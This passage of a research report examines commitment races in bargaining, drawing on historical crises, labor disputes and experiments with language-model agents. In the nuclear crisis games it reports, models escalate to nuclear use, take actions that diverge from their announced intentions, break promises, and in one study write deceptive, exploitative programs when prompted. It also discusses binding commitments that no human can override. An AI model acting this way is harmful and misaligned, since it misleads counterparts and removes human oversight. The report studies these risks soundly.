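Speed alone does not explain the outcomes, since the Cuban crisis moved faster than the one in 1914. Kennedy had six days to think before he made his demand. Austria-Hungary had longer, but used the time to prepare an ultimatum it wanted Serbia to reject. A slower crisis in 1962 might have been more dangerous, because ships and planes would have kept meeting under tense conditions. Kennedy was helped more by the gap between announcing the quarantine and having to use force, whereas the German war plan had almost no such gap.

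Private contact was not enough either. In 1914 the kaiser and the tsar were exchanging personal telegrams, and every government had ambassadors in the other capitals. Unlike them, Robert Kennedy had a specific offer that the president could carry out. The other channels in 1962 were poor. Khrushchev's letter of October 26 took about twelve hours to reach Washington, and the two governments set up a direct line the following year.

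An offer is also worth little if the person making it can't control the people who would carry it out. Vienna could not tell whether to believe Bethmann Hollweg or Moltke. While Khrushchev was looking for a way out, he learned that his own officers had shot down an American plane. The tariff fight never depended on subordinates in this way, because the government can refund the money if a customs officer charges the wrong rate.

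## How language-model agents behave in bargaining and crisis games

In simulated nuclear crises with language models on both sides, the models used nuclear weapons in almost every game and rarely retreated. When they divided money or traded goods, they mostly asked for about half or less, and they haggled without making binding commitments. Much of this difference comes from how the games were designed, because the crisis simulation rewarded escalation and offered no settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting.

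### Nuclear crises between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all. On every turn, each side stated an intention and chose an action that did not have to match it. The other side saw both only afterward. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war.

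At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, the escalation reached threats to destroy cities. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out war.

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from symbolic gestures to surrender, and no model ever chose one. But in about 7 percent of their choices, the models returned all their forces to their pre-crisis positions, which most people would call backing down. Payne's conclusion that the models never backed down, and only reduced the level of violence, is therefore slightly too strong.

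After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side lowered its level of escalation only 25 percent of the time. This rate is per move, though, and each side has many chances to retreat in a crisis with many moves.

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in them:

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
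| Games Claude Sonnet 4 won | 100% | 33% |
| Games Gemini 3 Flash won | 25% | 38% |
| Games GPT-5.2 won | 0% | 75% |
| Games in which GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 typically went no further than moving tactical weapons forward when there was no deadline, but it typically threatened to destroy cities when there was one. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint, and some still predicted it on the turn when GPT-5.2 struck.

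Unions and firms often settle at a deadline, but these models had no agreement they could sign. The side that held more territory when time ran out won, so a side that was behind on the last turn had nothing to lose by escalating.

The games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios than the games without them. In one, each leader was told that the other was about to launch a nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, losing meant the end of the leader's government. Payne acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios. But GPT-5.2 also escalated unusually far in the two milder deadline games, a contest over minerals and a territorial standoff, so the alarming scenarios can't be the whole explanation.

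### What the simulation rewarded

The scoring made concessions a poor choice. The side that escalated further gained territory, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions. A side that made a concession therefore lost more territory than one that stood still, and got no settlement in return. The models couldn't see the numbers assigned to the actions, but they saw the results after every turn. Some prompts also told them that they would lose their allies if they appeared weak.

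In the simulation, every gain for one side was an equal loss for the other, so the sides had no surplus to protect. A nuclear exchange counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. We therefore can't use the results to estimate the share of the surplus destroyed, which is the last term in the formula for expected loss. They are mainly evidence about the third term, the chance that neither side yields in time, and probably make it look too high.

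They provide little evidence about the first term, because nothing bound the models. A model could retreat on any turn, and its stated intentions predicted its actions poorly. Claude Sonnet 4 had announced 84 percent of its mild actions, but most of its more serious actions went further than it had announced.

Role-play also influenced the models' reasoning. Each model received a biography of the leader it was playing, and one of the two biographies described its leader as "prone to dramatic gestures". When Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was useful, it was partly repeating its instructions.

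Even so, the rules and roles don't fully explain behavior, because different models acted differently under the same ones. In a scenario about keeping allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns. Each result comes from a single game, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

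No human players took part, and the historical record is not a fair comparison, since real leaders could negotiate and expected to suffer in a war. Payne cites a closer comparison from 2024, in which Max Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. That year, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues also found that several early models tended to escalate in simpler war games.

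### Changing the prompt, the role or the reward

Other recent crisis games help show what causes escalation. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, played out a dispute between allies over Greenland. All eight escalated more often after a prompt that primed them for coercion, and framing the dispute in terms of norms strongly reduced escalation. Since the models were the same in each case, the difference came from the prompt. Escalation in this study included harsh rhetoric and economic pressure, which are much milder than what Payne's models did.

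Calling a decision a game can also change how a model responds. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models in the experiment took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A launch in a simulation is therefore weak evidence of what a model would recommend in a real crisis. The refusals are not very reassuring either, because someone could describe a real crisis to a model as a game.

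The effect of the reward is clearest in *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game for two models in which launching a nuclear weapon is one way to win. The launch rate was 78 percent. Models typically built a uranium economy and a missile silo, scouted the map and fired as soon as they were ready. Winning by conventional means required escorting tanks and air defenses across a partly hidden map, and only three models managed it. Models launched so often mostly because it was the easiest way to win, not because they accepted a risk of mutual destruction to get a better deal.

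### Ultimatum, Nash demand and chicken games

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 standard games. In the Nash demand game, with 100 tokens to divide, Anthropic's models asked for 32 to 41 percent on average. When 16 mostly cheaper models from seven companies played one another, their average demands in bargaining games ranged from 32 to 51 percent.

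These averages suggest that the second term, the chance of incompatible demands, was fairly low, but they don't give an impasse rate. A model that averages 40 tokens may sometimes ask for 60, and two players whose demands total more than 100 lose everything. Asking for too little is also wasteful because nobody gets the unclaimed tokens. Two players who each ask for 41 lose 18 percent of the total, and two who each ask for 32 lose 36 percent. When the second player in Poulsen's experiment visibly committed, most people asked for exactly half and wasted less.

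That comparison is rough, because most of Affonso's games lasted ten rounds with the same opponent. The most advanced models also played only against fixed programs, once in each setting. If a program claimed more than half, a model's low demand may have been a sensible response rather than modesty.

In chicken, 20 of the 25 models went straight in fewer than 9 percent of rounds. If two such models chose independently, they would crash less than 1 percent of the time. But models that almost always swerve are easy to exploit, because a rival that visibly commits to going straight can expect them to give way.

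Smaller models did worse in a one-shot version. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had each of 13 models play a copy of itself without communicating. They told each model that it was playing the same model and should maximize its own reward. A score of 1 meant the best joint result, and 0 meant the result of an equilibrium in which players who can't coordinate choose at random. In the game of chicken with payoffs of 7, 6, 2 and 0, each driver in that equilibrium goes straight a third of the time, so they crash in one game out of nine.

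Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna scored well above zero in chicken. Most of the 11 smaller open-weight models scored close to zero, and the worst scored −0.21. Copies of the same model tend to make the same choice, which helps when both should swerve but hurts when they need to act differently. In games that rewarded choosing different actions, several of the smaller models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result. If one side has to commit and the other give way, identical agents may both commit.

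The ultimatum game is a better test of whether greedy commitments would succeed, because it shows whether an agent will refuse a bad offer. Affonso found that Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 percent of the total as proposers, while humans average about 40 percent. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarizes several experiments in which models rejected low offers, as people do, unless instructed to act as purely rational maximizers.

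That instruction could matter a great deal in a commitment race. In Jena, people probably kept their binding demands moderate partly because others would refuse greedy ones. An agent that accepts any positive amount removes this restraint. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviewed 15 comparisons of models with people and found that models were generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to the theoretical equilibrium than people were. Fairness and equilibrium play are nearly opposite tendencies in an ultimatum game, where a fair-minded responder rejects an insulting offer and an equilibrium player accepts it.

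Results also go out of date quickly. Affonso tested models on the prisoner's dilemma, where both players gain if both cooperate but each gains more by defecting, and on similar games. OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated half the time, and its later GPT-5 Nano only 1.5 percent of the time. The cooperation rate of Google's small models rose from 8 to 57 percent over several generations. Cooperative models did not make smaller demands in bargaining, so these trends don't predict how newer models will bargain.

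### Agents that trade for people

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude models buy and sell belongings for them in December 2025. Each agent had $100 to spend and negotiated without consulting its owner. In the version of the market that counted, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

The agents compromised readily. In one negotiation over an old folding bicycle, the seller's agent suggested $75 and the buyer's offered $55. The seller's agent proposed splitting the difference, and they settled on $65. If the two opening prices had been binding, there would have been no sale.

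In parallel versions of the market, Anthropic randomly gave some people a weaker model. The stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, sold the same item for about $2.70 more than the weaker one did, and paid about $2.50 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

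More than 500 items were on offer, so most did not sell. An unsold item represents a lost surplus only if some buyer valued it more than its owner did, so the share of unsold items isn't an impasse rate. The setting was unusually friendly, because the owners were colleagues, the stakes were small, and an agent could reject one offer and look for another.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a much larger trial, a competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues. People wrote and repeatedly refined instructions for negotiating agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations. The agents' behavior reflected the competitors' ideas about how to negotiate as well as the underlying models. Results depend on the instructions even when every model gets the same ones. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which tested models as buyers and sellers in a supply chain, warns that the models' shares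 reflect a common set of prompts and are not estimates of how models bargain without them.

### Promises, programs and binding plans

Unlike the experiment with students in Jena, none of these games let two language models make irrevocable demands at the same time, so they provide no estimate of the first term, the chance that both sides commit. Other experiments have tested parts of the process.

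An announcement alone does not bind a model. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), models saw what every player had publicly promised to do in one of six games, then chose their own actions in private. They readily broke promises when they gained by it. But the experimenters wrote the promises, so the models were breaking their word only in a limited sense. Models might keep promises they made themselves more often, although Payne's models often broke those too.

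Making the first proposal can help language-model agents, as it does people. *Information Bargaining* (2025) studied games in which a sender decides what to reveal and a receiver decides how to act. Part of the sender's advantage came from proposing first rather than from knowing more. But the experimenters tested five models and kept only the two whose answers agreed with established theory, so the result is more a check on the theory than evidence of how models usually behave.

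A stronger form of commitment is to hand the decision to a computer program that the other side can read. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could understand such programs. They showed the models 239 strategies for the prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would always cooperate with a cooperative partner for ten rounds. The best model was right 88 percent of the time when comments and revealing names were removed. If two agents each misread 12 percent of programs independently, at least one would make a mistake in about 23 percent of encounters.

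Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code while running, and after each match the model could study that code and write a new program. They instructed the model to maximize its score, to do so without deception or exploitation, or to use deception where that helped.

The prompt clearly affected the programs. Agents told to deceive made the most attempts to exploit their opponents, while those told to avoid deception concentrated on defending themselves. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate number of points to the others. The outcome also depended on the game. In a simulation where successful types became more common, purely self-interested agents took over in a coin-collecting game, while either cooperative or deceptive agents could persist in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

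After the first match, the programs relied less on reading code and more on what had happened in earlier rounds. Readable commitments may therefore influence the other side less than the theory assumes. Neither game was a commitment race, though. In chicken, the best response to a player who has committed to driving straight is to swerve. Committing to defect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma gains nothing, because the other player's best response is also to defect.

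Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, let agents bind themselves, but only together. The agents learned by trial and error to maximize their own long-term rewards, and were not language models. In each round, every agent proposed an action for itself, saw the others' proposals and decided whether to commit to the combined plan. If all committed, they had to carry it out. If any refused, each could take any action.

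Suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Without commitments, each does better by defecting, so both get 1. Under these commitment rules, both can propose to cooperate. If both then commit, each gets 3. If either refuses, they return to the ordinary game and each gets 1. Zhu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. In their experiments, the agents often reached mutually beneficial commitments and earned more than agents trained by several other methods.

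These rules prevent a race because no agent can be bound alone. An agent gains nothing by committing first, and a clash can't become binding unless both sides accept it, so the second term is close to zero by design. The rules don't guarantee a deal, however. In chicken, both drivers could propose to go straight and refuse to commit to the resulting crash, and they would then have to play the ordinary game.

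## Whether AI agents would race harder than people

AI agents could commit faster and more firmly than people can, but they may also be better at choosing demands that don't clash. No experiment has shown which effect would be larger. The most worrying implication of the human evidence is that people have usually limited the damage from a clash by backing down, and AI commitments could make that impossible.

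The table lists the main ways in which bargaining between AI agents might differ from bargaining between people.

| Difference | Likely effect on losses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments written into code hold more reliably | Up | Argument alone |
| Rivals gain by using agents they can't overrule | Up | Argument, plus military precedents |
| Similar agents may expect the same split | Down | Experiments with AI, mixed results |
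| Agents can read each other's code | Down | Experiments with AI, mixed results |
| A decisive encounter may happen only once | Up | Experiments with people |
| Agents can rehearse in simulation | Down | Argument alone |
| Nobody can quietly reinterpret a commitment | Up | Human strikes and crises |
| Code can include precise exceptions | Down | Argument alone |

### Committing more often and more firmly

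Kokotajlo gives several reasons to expect commitment races to cause more trouble between AIs than between people. An AI could bind itself by editing its own code, and others might be able to check the edit. Some AIs may be hard to retaliate against. An AI may also care less about its reputation if it doesn't expect to meet other powerful agents who would take advantage of weakness. None of these points has experimental support yet.

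More reliable commitments could do harm even if AI agents attempted them no more often than people do. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, impasse becomes much more common as commitments become more likely to hold.

Developers will still have good reasons to give agents the ability to make credible commitments. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al.) calls this ability "dual-use". An AI could commit to erasing confidential information after a negotiation, which people can't do because they can't forget at will. But a ransomware gang could use the same ability to guarantee that it will restore a victim's files after payment, and a victim who trusts the guarantee is more likely to pay.

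Rivals may also want to give up control over their own agents. Hammond and colleagues point out that some threats are believable only if no human can step in to stop them, which gives each side a reason to leave the decision to a machine. The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack had incapacitated the country's leaders. In an ultimatum game experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy, delegating helped responders when proposers could see the delegate's contract.

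Current language models often don't do what they announce, so they would need additional mechanisms to bind themselves. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni suggests that an agent might hand the negotiation to a successor trained to follow a particular rule, or use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to show others what it will do. Agents in DiGiovanni's model can also commit in stages. An agent might first rule out accepting less than half and settle on an exact demand later, which would reduce the pressure to bind itself while it knows little.

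Committing early can be a good choice. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some mutually beneficial deals depend on shared uncertainty. Two rivals who don't know which of them will end up stronger may both want to promise now to share the gains, but once they know, the stronger one has no reason to sign.

### Choosing demands that fit together

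Two copies of the same model should have an advantage in chicken. If each knows that the other will reason exactly as it does, it can rule out the outcomes in which only one swerves. The remaining options are to crash together or swerve together, so both swerve. Experiments with AI only partially support this argument, since most of the models that Sinishaw and colleagues tested against themselves did not reach this outcome.

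Agents from different companies can't rely on being identical. Similar training data may still give them similar ideas about a fair split, and in Affonso's games the average demands were mostly below half. But an even split is an obvious answer only when the two sides are in similar positions.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs go to war over the definition of bullying. Two AIs could similarly disagree about how to divide 100 units of computing power if the first can use all of it but the second can use only 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50 units, which maximizes the product of their gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first 67 and the second 33, so that each gets two thirds of the most it could use. If the first AI has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the second to the Nash solution, they demand 117 units in total. Bolton and Karagözoğlu's human bargainers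 disagreed in the same way over the salary budget.

People can learn to make compatible demands, as they did in Jena, but it takes practice. Powerful AIs might face a decisive encounter only once. They could rehearse for it in simulation, since the same code can run many times on different inputs, as Hammond and colleagues note. But they also warn that an agent trained against too narrow a range of negotiating tactics could become catastrophically overconfident when the stakes are high.

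Agents might also avoid a clash by reading each other's code before they commit. Theorists have known for decades that a program can safely cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls such early designs brittle because they require the code to match exactly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) recounts a 2013 tournament in which programs could read their opponents' code, but analyzing it was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Language models are better at this, but even the best one that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested misjudged about one program in eight, which is a high error rate if the resulting commitment can't be undone.

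AI agents would still have a reason to race even if they could read each other's programs perfectly. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) observes that if neither player would gain by changing only their own fixed action in the original game, the same pair of actions remains an equilibrium when players submit programs that can read each other. In chicken, it is therefore an equilibrium for one program to always go straight and the other to always swerve, and each side would still prefer to be the one that goes straight.

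An agent may also choose not to look at its rival's commitment. In DiGiovanni's model, agents can do this so that a rival has nothing to gain by committing first, but the rival may do the same. Poulsen's experiment with people suggests that refusing to look works only if the other side knows about the refusal. Poulsen did not test what happens when both players refuse.

### Whether intelligence helps

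Kokotajlo argues that learning about a rival can weaken an agent's position. Suppose a simple agent commits to taking 90 percent of the surplus without thinking about anyone else. A more capable agent predicts that the simple agent won't back down, so it accepts the remaining 10 percent. The more capable agent is easier to exploit because it can predict the commitment, which could not otherwise have influenced it.

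Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, thinks a capable agent would avoid this trap by refusing to reward such commitments. Suppose an agent considers half the surplus fair, and a rival demands 80 percent. The agent can accept with a probability of 62 percent and otherwise refuse, leaving both with nothing. The rival then gets 49.6 percent of the surplus on average, slightly less than if it had asked for half. A small disagreement about fairness leads to impasse less often. If the rival demands 60 percent, the agent can accept 83 percent of the time and still make the demand unprofitable, so only about one bargain in six fails.

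The moderate commitments in Jena are human evidence that refusals can discourage greed, at least among players who have time to learn from them.

Anthony DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, objects that the policy works only if the rival adopts it too or adjusts its demand in response. The fair-minded agent keeps its policy independent of the rival's to avoid being exploited. The rival may do the same, and commit to demanding 80 percent without finding out how the agent will react. The agent's refusals then come too late to deter the rival, and they destroy the surplus in 38 percent of such meetings. A rival that sincerely considers 60 percent fair could also use the same method to punish the agent for insisting on half.

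DiGiovanni also denies that general competence implies competence at bargaining. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and more capable agents may find a technical way to achieve it, such as a promise to cooperate if the other does. In a bargain, each side prefers a different efficient outcome. Greater ability may help them find a compromise, but it may also help each side press its own demand. Agents may also become powerful enough to fight over high stakes well before they master bargaining, and they may have learned different habits from different opponents.

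A little evidence from AI suggests that better reasoning doesn't automatically bring cooperation. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* cites a 2026 benchmark in which stronger reasoners defected more readily when they played only once. But the benchmark covered social dilemmas, where everyone would gain from cooperating, rather than races to commit.

The two sides are closer than they seem. DiGiovanni expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more opponents will accept a fair demand than a greedy one. Kokotajlo also expects them to handle these situations better than people do. They disagree with Yudkowsky mainly about how confident anyone can be about this, which matters a great deal if a single failure could be disastrous.

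### Acting on an earlier plan

Some theorists hope that agents can escape the race through *updatelessness*, which means acting on the policy they would have chosen before learning anything about the situation. Martín Soto illustrates the idea with a coin toss in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. If the coin lands heads, the agent can choose to pay $100 for nothing in return. If it lands tails, the agent receives $1,000, but only if it would have paid after heads. Before the toss, planning to pay is worth $450 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $100, so an ordinary agent refuses, while an updateless agent pays because that was part of the best plan before the toss.

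In chicken, an updateless agent follows the plan that would have been best beforehand, even after it learns that its rival has thrown out the steering wheel. If that plan was to keep going, perhaps because it discourages rivals from committing, the agent keeps going, so it doesn't need to rush into a binding commitment. Yudkowsky, replying to Soto, adds that such an agent never needs to avoid information, since learning something can't make it abandon a plan it would have wanted to keep.

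Soto accepts this but thinks it leaves most of the problem unsolved, because the agent still has to decide how far its actions should depend on what its rival does. An agent that always adapts avoids crashes but lets rivals exploit it, while one that never adapts prevents exploitation but may crash. The better choice depends on what the agent initially believed about its rivals.

Two updateless agents playing Chicken can therefore still crash. If each starts out thinking the other will probably swerve, both will plan to go straight. DiGiovanni makes the same point and concludes that updatelessness prevents only careless commitments, such as one an agent makes before considering another definition of fairness.

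Soto also questions the assumption that a superintelligence would find a way around the problem. As a system gets better at the board game Go, it can beat humans more easily, but not a copy of itself. Bargaining may be more like playing a copy, because more capable agents are better at cooperating but also better at tricking each other. Soto allows that the ability to cooperate may improve faster, but sees no compelling argument that it will. He thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligences would coordinate easily.

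Competition might eliminate agents that stake everything on their initial beliefs, since they will sometimes get into ruinous fights. But agents that always adapt may lose most of their resources to bullies, so it is unclear which kind would survive. This part of the debate relies on arguments, without empirical evidence.

### A solution that its author came to doubt

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued more optimistically that agents with artificial superintelligence (ASI) don't need to hurry. An agent only has to commit before it studies its rival closely enough to predict the rival's commitment, and it can put off that study for as long as it likes. Both sides could then think carefully and choose moderate demands.

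The post also proposed a way to limit the losses from small errors. Suppose each side demands 51 percent of a pie, leaving the other 49 percent. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 percent, and only 6 percent of the pie is lost. But the losses grow quickly as the demands overlap more. If both demanded 60 percent, each would get 20 percent, and 60 percent of the pie would be lost.

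The author soon noticed what might be a fatal flaw. An otherwise firm agent can gain by giving in to any rival that became immovable without knowing the agent would make this exception. The exception can't have encouraged such a rival, but if agents make it, rivals that commit blindly get what they want, and committing blindly becomes a winning strategy again. The author had also begun to doubt that an agent could think about its own commitment without accidentally imagining its rival accurately enough to be influenced. The author still thinks the destruction rule might keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

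### Backing down

The human evidence is most directly relevant to what happens after a clash. In the 30-point game without computer players, the average loss would have been almost seven times as large if people had made the same demands but been unable to concede.

Outside the laboratory, people often backed down while hiding that they were doing so, as Boeing did with its "final" offer and Kennedy did with the missiles in Turkey. They relied on vague wording, secrecy or a plausible excuse, which are all much harder to use when the commitment is written in code that a rival can check line by line.

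Hammond and colleagues list rigid and mistaken commitments among the main dangers of letting agents bind themselves. For instance, a false alarm in a nuclear submarine's warning system could make an automated threat go into effect when nobody had attacked. In a network of agents, a few commitments could also trigger many others.

Keeping a person nominally in charge may not be enough. Hammond and colleagues describe an automated American missile defense system that shot down a British plane during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system, but they trusted it. Kennedy, by contrast, had days to reconsider an air strike on Cuba.

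A bad commitment could also outlast the system that made it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni worries that early AIs or their developers will rush into crude commitments that prevent later systems from using better ways to limit conflict. DiGiovanni's impression is that current models are mostly bad at reasoning about such methods, even when given substantial background material.

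Software has one advantage over people, because its commitments can include exact conditions. In DiGiovanni's example, a program demands everything if it can prove that its rival would eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. A careful designer could also include exceptions for false alarms or for a rival that has already committed. But the designer has to think of the exceptions in advance, and a rival may try to exploit each one.

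Agents could regain some flexibility by writing their commitments in ordinary language for a model to interpret, as players do in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*. The model could then allow for situations nobody had foreseen, but this flexibility would also give a rival less reason to believe the commitment would hold.

### How much a clash would destroy

The size of the loss probably depends more on what the agents control than on how they reason. DiGiovanni suggests that AIs might bargain over things such as legal settlements and computing power. Many such disputes would resemble wage talks, in which even a strike usually destroys only a small share of the surplus because work eventually resumes. But if agents controlled weapons, a clash could do permanent damage.

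Copying could also concentrate the losses. Suppose a bargaining policy has a 1 percent chance of containing an error that always leads to impasse. If 10,000 agents each had an independently designed policy, about 100 of them would fail. If all 10,000 were copies of one policy, there would be a 1 percent chance that every agent had the error and a 99 percent chance that none did. The average loss would be the same in both cases. Hammond and colleagues list correlated failures among similar agents as a separate risk. Human bargainers are more varied, so thousands of them seldom make the same mistake at the same time.

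## Devices that reduce losses from commitments

Binding arbitration has the best record of preventing costly clashes, at least in labor disputes. Cooling-off periods, which many governments have tried, seem to do little to prevent them. For AI agents, theorists have designed other devices that address commitment races more directly, but experimenters have tested only parts of them.

### Waiting before a commitment takes effect

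A cooling-off period makes a union wait before it can strike. Many Canadian provinces have required one, lasting between 2 and 21 days, in the hope that the two sides would use the time to find a compromise.

Cramton, Gunderson and Tracy (1999), in *The Effect of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Strikes and Wages*, studied 4,340 private-sector negotiations in Canada between 1967 and 1993. On average, 16 percent of negotiations involved a strike, and they estimated that ten days of cooling off reduced this share by 0.8 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be anything from a 9-point fall to an 8-point rise. Cooling-off periods did not significantly shorten strikes either.

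The required waiting periods did affect wages, which were about 4 percent lower for every ten days of waiting. During the wait, a union can pressure the firm only by holding out under the old contract, which is a weaker threat than a strike. A rule meant to be neutral therefore seems to have favored employers. A compulsory delay for AI agents could likewise favor whichever side loses less by waiting.

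Mandatory strike votes did better in the same data. Where the law required a majority of union members to approve a strike, the share of negotiations with a strike was 7.5 percentage points lower, a statistically significant difference. Cramton and colleagues infer that unions sometimes strike without majority support. The equivalent for an AI agent would be requiring its owner to approve any binding commitment. This would help if the agent was more aggressive than its owner, but not if the owner wanted an aggressive agent.

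However, in later data from 1978 to 2008, Campolieti, Hebdon and Dachis found that Canadian bargaining laws had no significant effect on how often strikes happened (*The Impact of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Strike Activity and Wage Settlements*).

Waiting may help more when the stakes are high. *Cooling-Off in Negotiations* (Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, 2008) reports an internet experiment that gave people 24 hours to think about an ultimatum offer. Rejections remained common after the delay when players were dividing ordinary amounts of cash. With lottery tickets for large prizes, people rejected fewer unfair offers to begin with, and the delay reduced rejections further.

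### The boomerang protocol

A delay should be more useful if each side can discover the other's commitment during it. This is the idea behind the boomerang protocol, a proposal for agents that make commitments on a shared system such as a blockchain. The name comes from the game of chicken, because a driver who throws out the steering wheel gets one chance to catch it again. The protocol has three main rules:

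- Every commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, such as one minute.
- Before the delay ends, the agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. Nobody else can read the decision until the delay is over.
- An agent's decision may depend on what a rival decides, but only if the rival's commitment becomes binding first.

Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units of computing power, and each wants to commit to taking 60.

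| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:01 | Agent A publishes a demand for 60 units |
| 0:02 | Agent B publishes a demand for 60 units before seeing A's |
| 0:50 | B submits a sealed decision: withdraw if A keeps its demand |
| 0:55 | A submits a sealed decision: keep |
| After 1:02 | Both reveal their decisions, and A gets 60 units and B gets 40 |

If the demands had been binding immediately, both agents would have got nothing. With the delay, B has no reason to insist. If A withdraws, B gets 60 units whether or not B's decision depended on A's. If A keeps its demand, B gets 40 by withdrawing and nothing by insisting. A can work this out, so it keeps its demand unless it thinks B is more than one-third likely to insist anyway.

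B might insist to build a reputation for ruthlessness that would help it in later bargains. The protocol still rewards speed, since A gets 20 more units than B for being one second faster. It may also encourage greedy demands. If A had demanded 95 units, B would still do better by accepting 5 than by insisting, unless B was willing to give up those 5 units to punish A.

The decisions have to be secret, because otherwise both agents would rush to announce that they were keeping their demands, and the race would start again. An agent could get around the secrecy by publicly instructing a trusted go-between to submit its decision. Agents could also avoid the delay by committing elsewhere, so the protocol works only if nearly everyone uses the same system and distrusts commitments made outside it.

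### Mediation

A mediator helps two sides reach an agreement but can't impose one. In the United States, the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service (FMCS) mediates between unions and employers. FMCS's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* (2026) reports that the parties settled 93.5 percent of the mediated cases the agency closed in fiscal 2024.

The 93.5 percent settlement rate doesn't show how much the mediators helped, because most negotiations succeed without them. In the 1970s and 1980s, only about 10 percent of negotiations over large American contracts led to a strike. The agency's definition of a settlement also doesn't exclude cases that settled only after a strike. And mediators work on an unusual selection of cases. The agency received more than 15,000 bargaining notices in 2024, but its mediators became active in only 2,318 negotiations. The settlement rate could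 be impressive if these were the hardest cases, but it could mean very little if many of the parties were already close to a deal.

In April 2025, the agency stopped mediating for bargaining units with fewer than 1,000 workers, or fewer than 250 in healthcare. Its results changed dramatically:

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with an active mediator | 2,318 | 684 |
| Mediated cases closed | 1,789 | 605 |
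| Of these, settled | 1,673 | 351 |
| Settlement rate | 93.5% | 58.0% |
| Share of large cases with an active mediator | 19.4% | 7.5% |

Every case used to calculate the fall to 58 percent had a mediator, so the fall does not show what happens without mediation. The agency was also handling a different mix of cases and may have closed some because it no longer had the staff to continue.

A better test would compare strike rates just below and just above the 1,000-worker limit, before and after April 2025. If mediation prevents strikes, strikes should have become more common among the smaller units that lost access to it. But mediators also became less active in large cases, so the difference in mediation between the two groups is smaller than the rule suggests. The official count of major stoppages leaves out units with fewer than 1,000 workers, so researchers would need another source, such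 as Cornell's Labor Action Tracker.

They would also need about 3,200 negotiations in each group for a simple comparison to reliably detect a rise in the strike rate from 8 to 10 percent. FMCS expects to mediate about 2,070 cases in fiscal 2026, nearly as many as before the cuts, but the opportunity may not last because the president has proposed closing the agency in 2027.

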